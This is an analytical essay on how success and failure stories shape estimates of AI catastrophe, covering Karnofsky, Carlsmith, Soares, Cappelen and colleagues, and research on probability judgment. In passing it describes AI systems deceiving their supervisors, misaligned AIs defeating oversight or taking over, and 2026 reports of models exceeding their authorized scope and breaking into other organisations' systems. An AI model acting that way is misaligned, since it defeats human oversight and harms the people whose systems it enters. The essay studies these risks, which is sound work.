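In October 2022, four months after "AGI Ruin", two forum users, Akash and Thomas, took a looser approach in *Possible miracles*, asking where a miracle might come from if humanity needed one. Akash, who wrote most of the post, found many of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. He and his colleagues had spent many hours studying ways to fail, and he thought it would be useful to practise thinking about ways to succeed.

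The list has 19 entries. Four concern new people and ideas, nine describe ways alignment might be easier than expected, and five describe ways there might be more time. The last is that researchers might learn to emulate human brains before AGI arrives and then run copies of alignment researchers a thousand times faster. This is similar to Arbital's example of a pivotal act.

Some of the entries describe lucky facts about AI. For example, neural networks might become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, because they would start to use human concepts. Other entries depend on what people do. An accident with a weaker system might persuade companies to spend more on safety, or the leaders of AI companies might talk more with alignment researchers. One entry is that some mixture of existing methods will be good enough, which Akash admitted was a strange thing to call a miracle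 unless one is very pessimistic about those methods.

He was uneasy about the word "miracle" in general because he thought it suggested a chance of success below 1% and encouraged people to wait and hope, but he found "Reasons for Hope" and "Possible Victory Conditions" too confident. He advised working backward from each miracle to projects that would make it more likely or help people notice it in time. Akash and Thomas gave no probabilities and did not say that the exercise had made them more hopeful.

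Most of the entries describe a helpful development without explaining how it would lead to success. If networks do become easier to interpret, somebody still has to use that knowledge to make a system safe, and then deal with everyone else's systems. Yudkowsky had also warned against betting on any particular miracle. He wrote that people who assume away one unpleasant fact soon assume away another, and end up planning for a world that is nowhere near the real one. Akash mostly avoided this problem because he used the miracles to come up with projects and did not assume that any of them would happen.

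### Surviving without a plan

The lack of a plan matters less if luck could be enough. Karnofsky argued that it could in *Success without dignity* (2023). He imagined a future in which the groups working on existential risk from AI hardly grow in size or influence and make no surprising discoveries. Even then, he thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He also thought that anyone nearly certain of a takeover has the burden of proof, because a takeover is a fairly specific event.

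Karnofsky's picture has two phases. In the first, developers build safe AI systems of roughly human ability. He thought this might be extremely hard or might need almost no effort, depending on several things that were difficult to predict. One is how often a system in training can earn approval by deceiving its supervisors. Another is what the system learns from approval. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and may find that easier to learn than successful deception. A third is whether supervisors check each step of the work, since a system has more room to cheat if they check only the result.

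He added precautions that companies could take without a breakthrough. They could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also attack their own systems to find flaws, which they might do anyway to avoid lawsuits.

In the second phase, people have to stop others from deploying dangerous systems. By then, large numbers of safe AIs could work on alignment, collect evidence of danger and help enforce standards. They would not have to keep up with AI progress for long, because a single success, such as a cheap alignment method, might be enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a later reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, starts from a similar hope that trustworthy AIs of about human ability could work on the remaining alignment problems.

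Part of this picture is out of date. Karnofsky wrote when the most capable models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its behaviour. He considered that mix relatively favourable and guessed that it would get worse. By 2026 reinforcement learning had become a major part of frontier training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its reinforcement learning in August and held back its largest planned run. In September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that a new model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Such failures make it less likely that models at around human level will be aligned without deliberate effort. Karnofsky never relied on that, however, and the failures do not show that his precautions would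 fail.

Karnofsky listed the three most common objections to his picture. AI might advance far past human level before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. Even human-level ability might be hard to get without ambitious, misaligned goals. And if attack is much easier than defence, a few misaligned AIs might destroy a world full of aligned ones. He thought each objection was plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. Even so, it could be likely that at least one was right. If each had an independent 40% chance, the chance of that would be 78%, although catastrophe would not be certain even if an objection was right.

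Yudkowsky had already rejected using safe AIs for alignment research. In an exchange in late 2021, he argued that any AI able to improve on human alignment research would be dangerous because the work requires so much power, and he compared asking for a safe one to asking for "nonwet water". Karnofsky's answer depends partly on how AI progress speeds up. If it mostly produces more AIs of human ability, people have a large workforce they can still supervise, but if it mostly produces cleverer AIs, people soon lose the ability to supervise them. He thought the second was more likely, though he found it hard to say.

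Karnofsky also appealed to history, writing that most successful human ventures look "like dumpster fires" from close up. His examples were the eradication of smallpox, recent advances in solar power and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. These show that people can succeed while making many mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that people can succeed without a plan, since the eradication of smallpox was an organized campaign with a clear goal.

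Karnofsky later said he preferred to think in terms of a playbook rather than a plan. In his view, people need a plan when they will fail by default, as they would if they wanted to start a company and did nothing. He did not think failure was the default with AI. His playbook had four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and better information security. A little progress on any one would help a little, even if people neglected the other three. The careful company is the most disputed part, and Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic and owned a stake in it.

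Nobody has observed any surviving worlds, so nobody knows whether they usually have plans at this stage. Yudkowsky inferred that they do from what he thought competent people would do. If survival takes that much competence, the lack of a plan is a very bad sign. But he and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it does, and the answer depends on how hard alignment is and how many mistakes people can survive.

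### What "no plan" can mean

People who say there is no plan may mean that none exists, that nobody has agreed on one, or that they find no existing plan convincing.

The claim that no plan exists was false by November 2021 at the latest. Even if it had been true, it would have justified a high P(doom) only if survival requires a plan and nobody will produce one in time. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's April post, includes the second condition in its summary of his view, which is that nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work "or is on track to find one".

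There was no agreed plan, and there still isn't one. This is a serious problem for any route that requires many governments or companies to do the same thing at once. It matters less for Hubinger's route, because he needed to persuade only the leading company and expected the rest to copy it. It matters least for Karnofsky's playbook, which allows people to work on different things for different reasons. Disagreement about plans is therefore weak support for a high P(doom) unless one also thinks that success requires close coordination.

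Yudkowsky himself claimed that no plan convinced him. Someone in that position can reasonably have a high P(doom), but mostly because of their reasons for rejecting the plans. Suppose a researcher rejects every plan because she believes that powerful systems will learn to deceive no matter what their developers do. That belief already gives her a high estimate. If she raises the estimate further because there is no plan, she counts the same belief twice. Someone who does not share the belief has little reason to adopt her estimate, except to the extent that they trust her judgment.

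The lack of a plan can also be evidence about the people working on alignment, rather than about how hard the problem is. A commenter under "AGI Ruin" defended researchers who ignored pivotal acts because they expected AI to improve gradually, but conceded that many people he spoke to had never thought about how to ensure overall success. Nate Soares of MIRI complained similarly in a passage quoted under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He was less hopeful because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits", not because of the difficulty of alignment alone. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400, and found very little research anywhere with a plan for solving the core problem within five years. More success stories would not remove these reasons for pessimism, though more researchers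 might.

### Whether any story changed an estimate

None of the participants in these exchanges reported that a success story had changed their P(doom). Hubinger began his post as a pessimist and did not say that writing it had made him less pessimistic. DiGiovanni thanked him for showing what success looked like to at least one alignment researcher, but did not report a changed estimate. A commenter who welcomed Karnofsky's essay had already doubted the gloomy odds before reading it. This is only weak evidence that success stories don't influence people's estimates, because people seldom announce such changes and those who comment on posts like these often have settled views.

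*Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, a January 2023 essay by an Anthropic employee, comes closest to a report of rising hope, and its reasons were mostly research results. Efforts to make language models helpful, harmless and honest had gone much better than the writer had expected a year earlier, as had interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The writer also expected that if one major AI company saw something that really frightened it, the others would agree to a moratorium. Events in 2026 partly tested this expectation. *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe how OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their work after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies made these decisions separately and did not declare a joint moratorium.

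The essay concluded that "high confidence in doom is unjustified", with doom defined as AI disempowering all humans before the end of the century. But when a reader asked for the less hopeful facts, the writer replied that hope is an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them, and that a P(doom) of about 0.1 was less credible than one of about 0.9.

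## How the choice of stories affects the estimated probability of catastrophe

Some people base their P(doom) on how likely a catastrophe feels to them. Others split an outcome into steps, put a probability on each and multiply. Each uncertain step lowers the product, so an outcome that seems to need many things to happen will look unlikely. People who use this method therefore tend to conclude that humanity will probably survive if they list the conditions for catastrophe, and that it probably won't if they list the conditions for survival.

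### Six conditions for catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one route to catastrophe into six conditions. He was then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The systems that worried him would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. His conditions, all with a deadline of 2070, were:

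1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
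6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The 65% for serious damage, for example, is the chance in a world that already has such systems, strongly wants them and finds the safe kind much harder to build. The overall probability is therefore the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The two 40% figures lower the result most. Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless the system hid them. The fifth condition, the end of human control, is far more severe than a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

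Carlsmith did not put much weight on the 5%. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six conditions. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. He set no deadline, so this is not a direct update of the figure for 2070.

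Carlsmith knew that his method could bias the answer. People may fail to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, in which case every extra step lowers the final estimate. To check for this, he rewrote the argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument for survival and got 95%. But the agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

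### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He suspected that the estimate came mostly from the method. If people try to look reasonably uncertain and give every step about 50%, an argument with *n* steps yields a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares called this the multi-stage fallacy.

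He argued that the later probabilities in such a chain should usually be very high, because when the first few steps of a forecast come true, the same cause often makes the rest come true. If companies deployed systems that did a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings, that would be evidence that the world responds badly to warnings, and the next failure would be more likely. Carlsmith was sympathetic to a related point, that few AIs would do so much damage and then stop, and had been thinking of revising his fifth condition.

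Soares was not satisfied with restating the argument as one about survival. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe is conjunctive, meaning that six conditions must all hold, and survival is disjunctive, meaning that the failure of any one condition is enough. If each condition has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of survival is 63 in 64. Soares wanted people to consider a conjunctive account of survival too. As an example, he supposed that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). The chance of all three is 22.5%. He said that these were not his own figures.

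Carlsmith replied that this result depends on the claim that humanity needs all three conditions, which is uncertain. For instance, he thought there was surely some chance of survival with less than twenty years. Allowing for survival without all three can change the answer a lot. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and has a one in five chance otherwise, its overall chance is about 38%.

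He also doubted that there was a general rule against long chains of claims, because some outcomes really do require several things to happen. His example was the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill lies in matching the steps of an argument to events that are really separate. He thought even the simplest case for catastrophe needed at least two separate claims, one that AI will arrive and another that everyone will die as a result, and he considered three steps close to the minimum.

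Judging by Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates, the method seems to have mattered less than their beliefs. On the three-step version, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then tried the six-step version, expecting a lower answer, and got 69%. The three extra steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith differed by 72 points on the three-step version.

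Much of that difference concerned how the world would respond to an accident. Soares pointed to COVID-19 as a warning that cost trillions of dollars and, in his view, taught governments almost nothing about pandemics. Carlsmith imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and expected research bans and intense international cooperation to follow. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he thought it unlikely that an AI could do so much damage without being able to kill everyone.

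In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (July 2022), Soares, posting as So8res, argued that ruin was the default, more than 90% likely within our lifetimes, and that survival required a long chain of events. He was answering people who thought he was predicting a long and improbable chain of events that ended in ruin. He listed about fifteen things that had to go right for survival. For example, the world has to offer some way of using an early AGI to prevent destruction, and a leading organisation has to know about it and have time to carry it out. Alignment researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation also has to recognise false solutions while under great pressure and avoid leaking its technology.

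Soares accepted that some of the fifteen conditions could substitute for others, and that they were correlated, since a civilization competent enough to meet one would probably meet more. He therefore did not multiply their probabilities. For the same reason, he wrote, no number of additional problems could push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, though he thought that chance was small.

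Most of his conditions are specific to one kind of success story, in which a single leading project performs a pivotal act. If governments stopped AI development together, for example, no project would need a lead of several years. Someone who knew only the first story could mistake its requirements for the requirements of survival. This is the clearest way a shortage of success stories might raise someone's P(doom).

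Soares allowed for other routes, such as emulating human brains before AGI arrives, although he was pessimistic about the alternatives to AGI that he knew of. He had also told Carlsmith that most of his hope came from some surprise he had not yet thought of. His estimate therefore already included only a little room for missing stories.

Commenters thought he had left out more. One, titotal, objected that he treated an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as almost certain without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger answered that human intelligence is a low bar, and cited Go, where only about a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and a professional's last win against the best AI. Another commenter named three possibilities missing from the model: a serious warning followed by an enormous effort, a later arrival of AGI, and very slow progress once AGI was close.

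### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives a more systematic list. It begins with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises is false. The paper discusses four such stories and raises objections to each.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. Against this, systems of human ability might improve their successors, and millions of such systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous even without superintelligence.
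- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to extremely powerful AI. But there is no worldwide agreement that the danger is real, the technology is profitable, and a country or company that stops still faces the risk created by its rivals.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. This requires only that they be indifferent to people. The difficulty is that they may compete with people for resources or resist human control, and if some system did leave everyone alone, companies would go on to build a more useful one.
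- **Oversight.** Some powerful systems would like to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safety measure sometimes fails, however, and new abilities may appear before anyone has a defence against them.

The last objection depends on the paper's timeframe of a few thousand years. Even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years if it never falls. The paper also defines destruction differently from Carlsmith. Its definition covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI governs and leaves people fairly free in their private lives. The paper's P(doom) and Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 are therefore probabilities of different outcomes over different periods.

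To calculate P(doom), Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection. They estimate the chance that each layer works if the ones before it have failed, and then multiply the chances of failure. If every layer has an even chance, humanity is destroyed with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. They work through five imaginary people:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
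|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does. Destruction requires all four stories to fail, so the optimist's estimate of doom is lower by a factor of 6,561. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to survival, where the optimist's estimate is only about three times the pessimist's.

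The paper concludes that P(doom) is at least about 5%, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. If someone gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together must prevent catastrophe in at least three-quarters of the remaining cases to keep the risk at 5% or below. The conclusion depends on the objections to each story, because the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out the strong optimist's numbers.

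### What an unlisted story changes

The authors mention that one could add an entry for "other survival stories", but leave the calculation to the reader. The new P(doom) is the old one multiplied by the chance that the added route to survival fails when the other four have failed. If this fifth route has a 50% chance of working in that situation, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 3.125%. With a 10% chance, it falls to about 5.6%. If the route always fails when the others do, P(doom) does not change, however likely the route seems when considered alone.

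This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the new story is that safe AIs will help researchers solve alignment. If alignment has failed because powerful systems deceive the people who test them, the helpers may be deceptive too, and the story adds little. A new story may also duplicate one already on the list. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a future in which people escape to planets that AI has no use for, and count it as a form of alignment because the AI is content to leave them alone. Adding escape as a fifth route would count it twice and make P(doom) too low.

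An estimate can also change when someone describes the same possibilities differently. The table below assigns equal probability to the items within each list.

| What the person lists | Implied P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Six conditions that catastrophe requires | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories, any one of which is enough | 6.25% |
| Three conditions that catastrophe requires | 12.5% |
| Two survival stories, either of which is enough | 25% |
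| Three conditions that survival requires | 87.5% |

The fourth row could describe the same beliefs as the second, with the two plateaus merged into one story and alignment and oversight merged into another. People who reflexively gave each story 50% would then report a P(doom) four times as high, simply because they considered fewer stories. The scarcity hypothesis depends on this effect, but giving each story 50% in both cases is a mistake, because a merged story should get a higher probability than either of its parts.

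In the table, however, people who know only a detailed failure story and split it into six uncertain steps get the lowest P(doom). Having more failure stories than success stories therefore raises the estimate only if people treat the failure stories as separate routes to disaster, or if they judge a story as a whole instead of multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

Participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp built a tree of the ways AI could become a threat, which Herrington presents in *We made a map of the doom debate*. Users can set a probability for each branch and see how sensitive their P(doom) is to each assumption.

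### Who has to tell a story

The philosophers expected survival stories to make readers take the danger more seriously. They observed that most writing about AI risk describes destruction, which sceptics naturally call speculative. If sceptics instead had to explain how humanity survives, they would find their own stories speculative too. This shifts the burden of proof onto people who doubt the risk.

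This is the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts. If the philosophers are right, a shortage of success stories has protected optimists, who never had to say which story they relied on. Bensinger's complaint that vague plans make people too hopeful supports the same conclusion. Karnofsky, however, put the burden of proof on people who are nearly certain of a takeover.

Neither side offered evidence about how readers react. Their reactions may depend on how a story is told, because *AI Survival Stories* lists objections to every route it describes, while a scenario such as Plan A tries to show how people could overcome the obstacles.

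### A different strategy for each story

A new story can change what people think they should do even if it leaves P(doom) unchanged. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each of their four stories calls for a different strategy.

If a technical plateau is coming, humanity needs to do very little to avoid destruction, and safety researchers should concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. If survival depends on oversight, it requires heavy investment in tools that detect and disable misaligned systems. If it depends on alignment, it requires technical research and perhaps also treating AI systems well. Systems that are neither devoted nor hostile to people may be more willing to live peacefully with those who grant them rights than with those who try to dominate them. Another proposal is to invest in the space industry, so that people and AIs have less reason to compete for resources.

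The cultural plateau has the most uncomfortable implications, because an accident may be what persuades humanity to impose a ban. In the paper's example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, humanity might have imposed a ban in time.

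They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident avoids real harm and any single accident may do little to bring about a ban. But they think researchers who take this story seriously should prepare to use accidents, including near misses, to win support for restrictions. These researchers may also have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for damage afterwards over licences that try to prevent it. The suspensions of work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that accidents can lead to restraint, but each was a temporary decision by a single company, while this story requires a worldwide ban that lasts for thousands of years.

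Failure stories create similar conflicts. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how a remedy for one disaster can make another more likely. Governments may want to restrict access to the strongest models and keep research secret to stop criminals or rival states from misusing AI. But these restrictions increase the danger that a few people gain too much power. The remedy for that danger is to spread access and make the government and companies more transparent about how they use AI themselves.

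These arguments give stronger support to the claim that missing stories affect strategy than to the claim that they affect P(doom). A researcher who has never considered a ban has no reason to prepare for the accident that might bring one about, whatever probability she assigns to catastrophe. But the paper describes what people should do if they accept a given story, and does not show that researchers chose their work this way.

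### What imagining an outcome does to its probability

Many public estimates of doom probably do not come from multiplying probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". If he is right, what influences a guess matters more than how probabilities are multiplied, and psychologists have studied such influences since the 1970s.

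*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought a Carter victory more likely than the other group did. In the second experiment, people imagined either a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their other predictions showed no such effect. Also asking people to explain the imagined result made no further difference.

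Carroll proposed that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily later, and that people judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily. This fits the scarcity hypothesis well, because people who have read many vivid accounts of catastrophe and few of success would find catastrophe easier to picture. However, his experiments used events that were already familiar to people, such as an election or a football season.

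Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy, and others that it caused symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the illness with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined it with obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to. A success story that readers struggle to picture might therefore make success seem less likely to them.

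Detail can also make an outcome seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break. The invasion and break together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because every case of the former includes a break. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

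Adding a step to a story can raise people's estimate of its probability if they judge the story as a whole. In a calculation like Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps, an added step can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. A reader of *AI 2027* might therefore come away with a higher P(doom) than a reader who puts a probability on each of its events. Added steps should also be able to make hopeful stories seem more likely, if the stories give each event a believable cause.

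Later researchers reproduced the error many times, but how often people make it depends on how the question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that fewer people made it when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) disagreed in advance about whether this kind of wording would remove the error, and found that the error still appeared under some versions.

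### When a branch is missing

The experiment closest to the problem of missing success stories is about cars that won't start. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram that grouped the possible causes into branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, with a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to that last branch. Others saw a version without several of the major branches. The last branch now covered the missing causes, so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%, having largely failed to notice what was missing. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake.

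By analogy, someone who lists many routes to catastrophe, only one or two routes to success and a final entry for "something else" will probably assign too little probability to that last entry. The resulting P(doom) will be too high if most of the unlisted routes lead to success, and too low if most lead to disaster. The experiment shows that people neglect what is missing, but not which kind of story is missing from the debate about AI.

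People often judge a category to be more likely when its contents are named. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked 120 Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category put them at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%. If the same effect applies to judgments about survival, people who consider several named survival stories should give a higher total probability than people who only hear that humanity "might survive somehow".

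But the examples have to be plausible. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people judged a category less likely when given unusual examples of it than when given none. A list of implausible survival stories might therefore make survival seem less likely. The three philosophers seem to have expected something like this when they asked sceptics to tell a survival story.

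### Whether experts are different

Expertise does not remove these effects. The people who thought an invasion and a diplomatic break together more likely than a break alone were professional analysts, and the mechanics overlooked missing branches in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier et al., 1995), 59 hospital doctors read about a patient with abdominal pain. One group saw two possible diagnoses and an entry for everything else, which they gave a 50% probability. The other group saw a longer list that also named some of the diagnoses covered by "everything else". They gave those diagnoses and the remaining possibilities a total of 69%.

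The political psychologist Philip Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, found the same problem when he asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of particular countries. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Specialists who liked to consider many points of view, and who were usually the better forecasters, were more affected than those who saw everything through one big idea. This is a problem for AI researchers who hope to improve their estimates by reading more scenarios, because open-mindedness seems to strengthen the effect.

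The comparison with AI researchers is still imperfect, because most of these experiments measured the effect of a few minutes of thought on a question that was new to the participants. Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith had thought about AI risk for years, and a single new story should matter less to someone who already has detailed reasons for an estimate. But years of attention to failure could have a much larger effect than a few minutes, and a short experiment cannot measure that.

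Some direct evidence about AI comes from three experiments on the general public, with 10,800 participants in total, reported by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, although they remained more worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured concern rather than probability estimates, and a headline contains much less than a story. Still, they show that what people read about AI can change how much they worry about its worst outcomes, at least for a short time.

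Studies of forecasters found much more stable opinions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and were paid partly for how persuasive they were, but the superforecasters and AI specialists hardly converged. By the end, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

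The institute then brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical to discuss their differences for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reported that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but even the best candidates would have closed only a small part of the gap. A major source of disagreement was how quickly and thoroughly AI would change the world, which affected how much evidence they thought a claim of catastrophe needed.

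These participants mostly exchanged arguments, so the study does not show how a detailed success story would have affected them. But the sceptics had heard many accounts of catastrophe and still estimated its probability at less than a hundredth of the other group's figure. If failure stories had so little effect on them, a shortage of success stories is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two groups.

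## Theories of victory and how precise they are

In military strategy, a theory of victory describes what would count as winning and how to get there. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies how AI might develop, applied the term to AI governance in 2024. The group had noticed that people usually describe their aim as a list of disasters to prevent. It thought they would plan more clearly, and work against each other less, if they also described the state they wanted to reach.

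Convergence calls that state an endgame. Its main feature is existential security, meaning that existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan the future carefully.

Convergence proposed tests for the endgame and for the strategy. An endgame has to last, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. It also has to keep humanity's options open, so a permanent world dictatorship would not pass even if it removed all danger from AI. The endgame does not have to be a happy future, because people can decide later what future they want.

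The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out a plan to persuade every major AI company to stop voluntarily at once. It also has to specify actions that somebody can take. The technical plateau that Cappelen and colleagues described is a survival story but not part of a theory of victory, because it would be a matter of luck.

Finally, the theory should work in many scenarios, because nobody knows how soon powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or how hard it will be to make safe. Convergence expected a good theory to be a set of conditional plans, with a different strategy for each kind of scenario.

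### Three candidates and the nuclear precedent

Convergence looked for precedents in the early debate about nuclear weapons and found two theories of victory. One was international agreement. Albert Einstein and, for a time, Edward Teller favoured a world government. Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in an understanding with the Soviet Union, but the attempt failed after Bohr had a bad meeting with Churchill. The other theory came from Bertrand Russell, who proposed that the United States use its monopoly on the bomb, which lasted until 1949, to make other countries either disarm or join a close alliance. He accepted that this might take one or two short wars.

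Both theories had the same endgame, central control of nuclear weapons, and differed only in strategy. Neither came about, and mutual deterrence followed. Convergence does not count this deterrence as existential security, because it works only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally.

The first of its three candidates for AI is a moratorium, in which governments jointly prevent AI development beyond some threshold. This would keep people safe as long as it held. They could still use less dangerous AI, and could lift the ban once they had reliable safeguards.

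The main weakness of a ban is enforcement. Nuclear weapons have one use, whereas powerful AI would have many profitable ones, so far more people would want to break the ban. Satellites and inspectors can often detect a nuclear programme, but a thief can copy a trained AI model. However, if powerful AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, would probably escape from the country that builds it, even a government that wants to dominate its rivals has a reason not to build it.

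A reader of Convergence's proposal raised another difficulty. Supporters of a moratorium usually think of controlling data centres, which the reader thought might be enough for ten or twenty years. But if algorithms keep improving until a personal computer can run a dangerous model, a permanent ban would have to cover personal computers too.

The second candidate is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops everyone else from building powerful AI. Several states could set it up together, or the first project to succeed could impose it on the rest. Imposing it would be a pivotal act and closely resembles Russell's proposal. A Leviathan would solve the enforcement problem, but any mistake in its design might be permanent. The writer Samuel Hammond wants a "bounded" version that people can still control, though an unwise or malicious person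 might then gain control of it. Convergence admitted that the theory leaves open who should build the Leviathan and when it should receive its powers.

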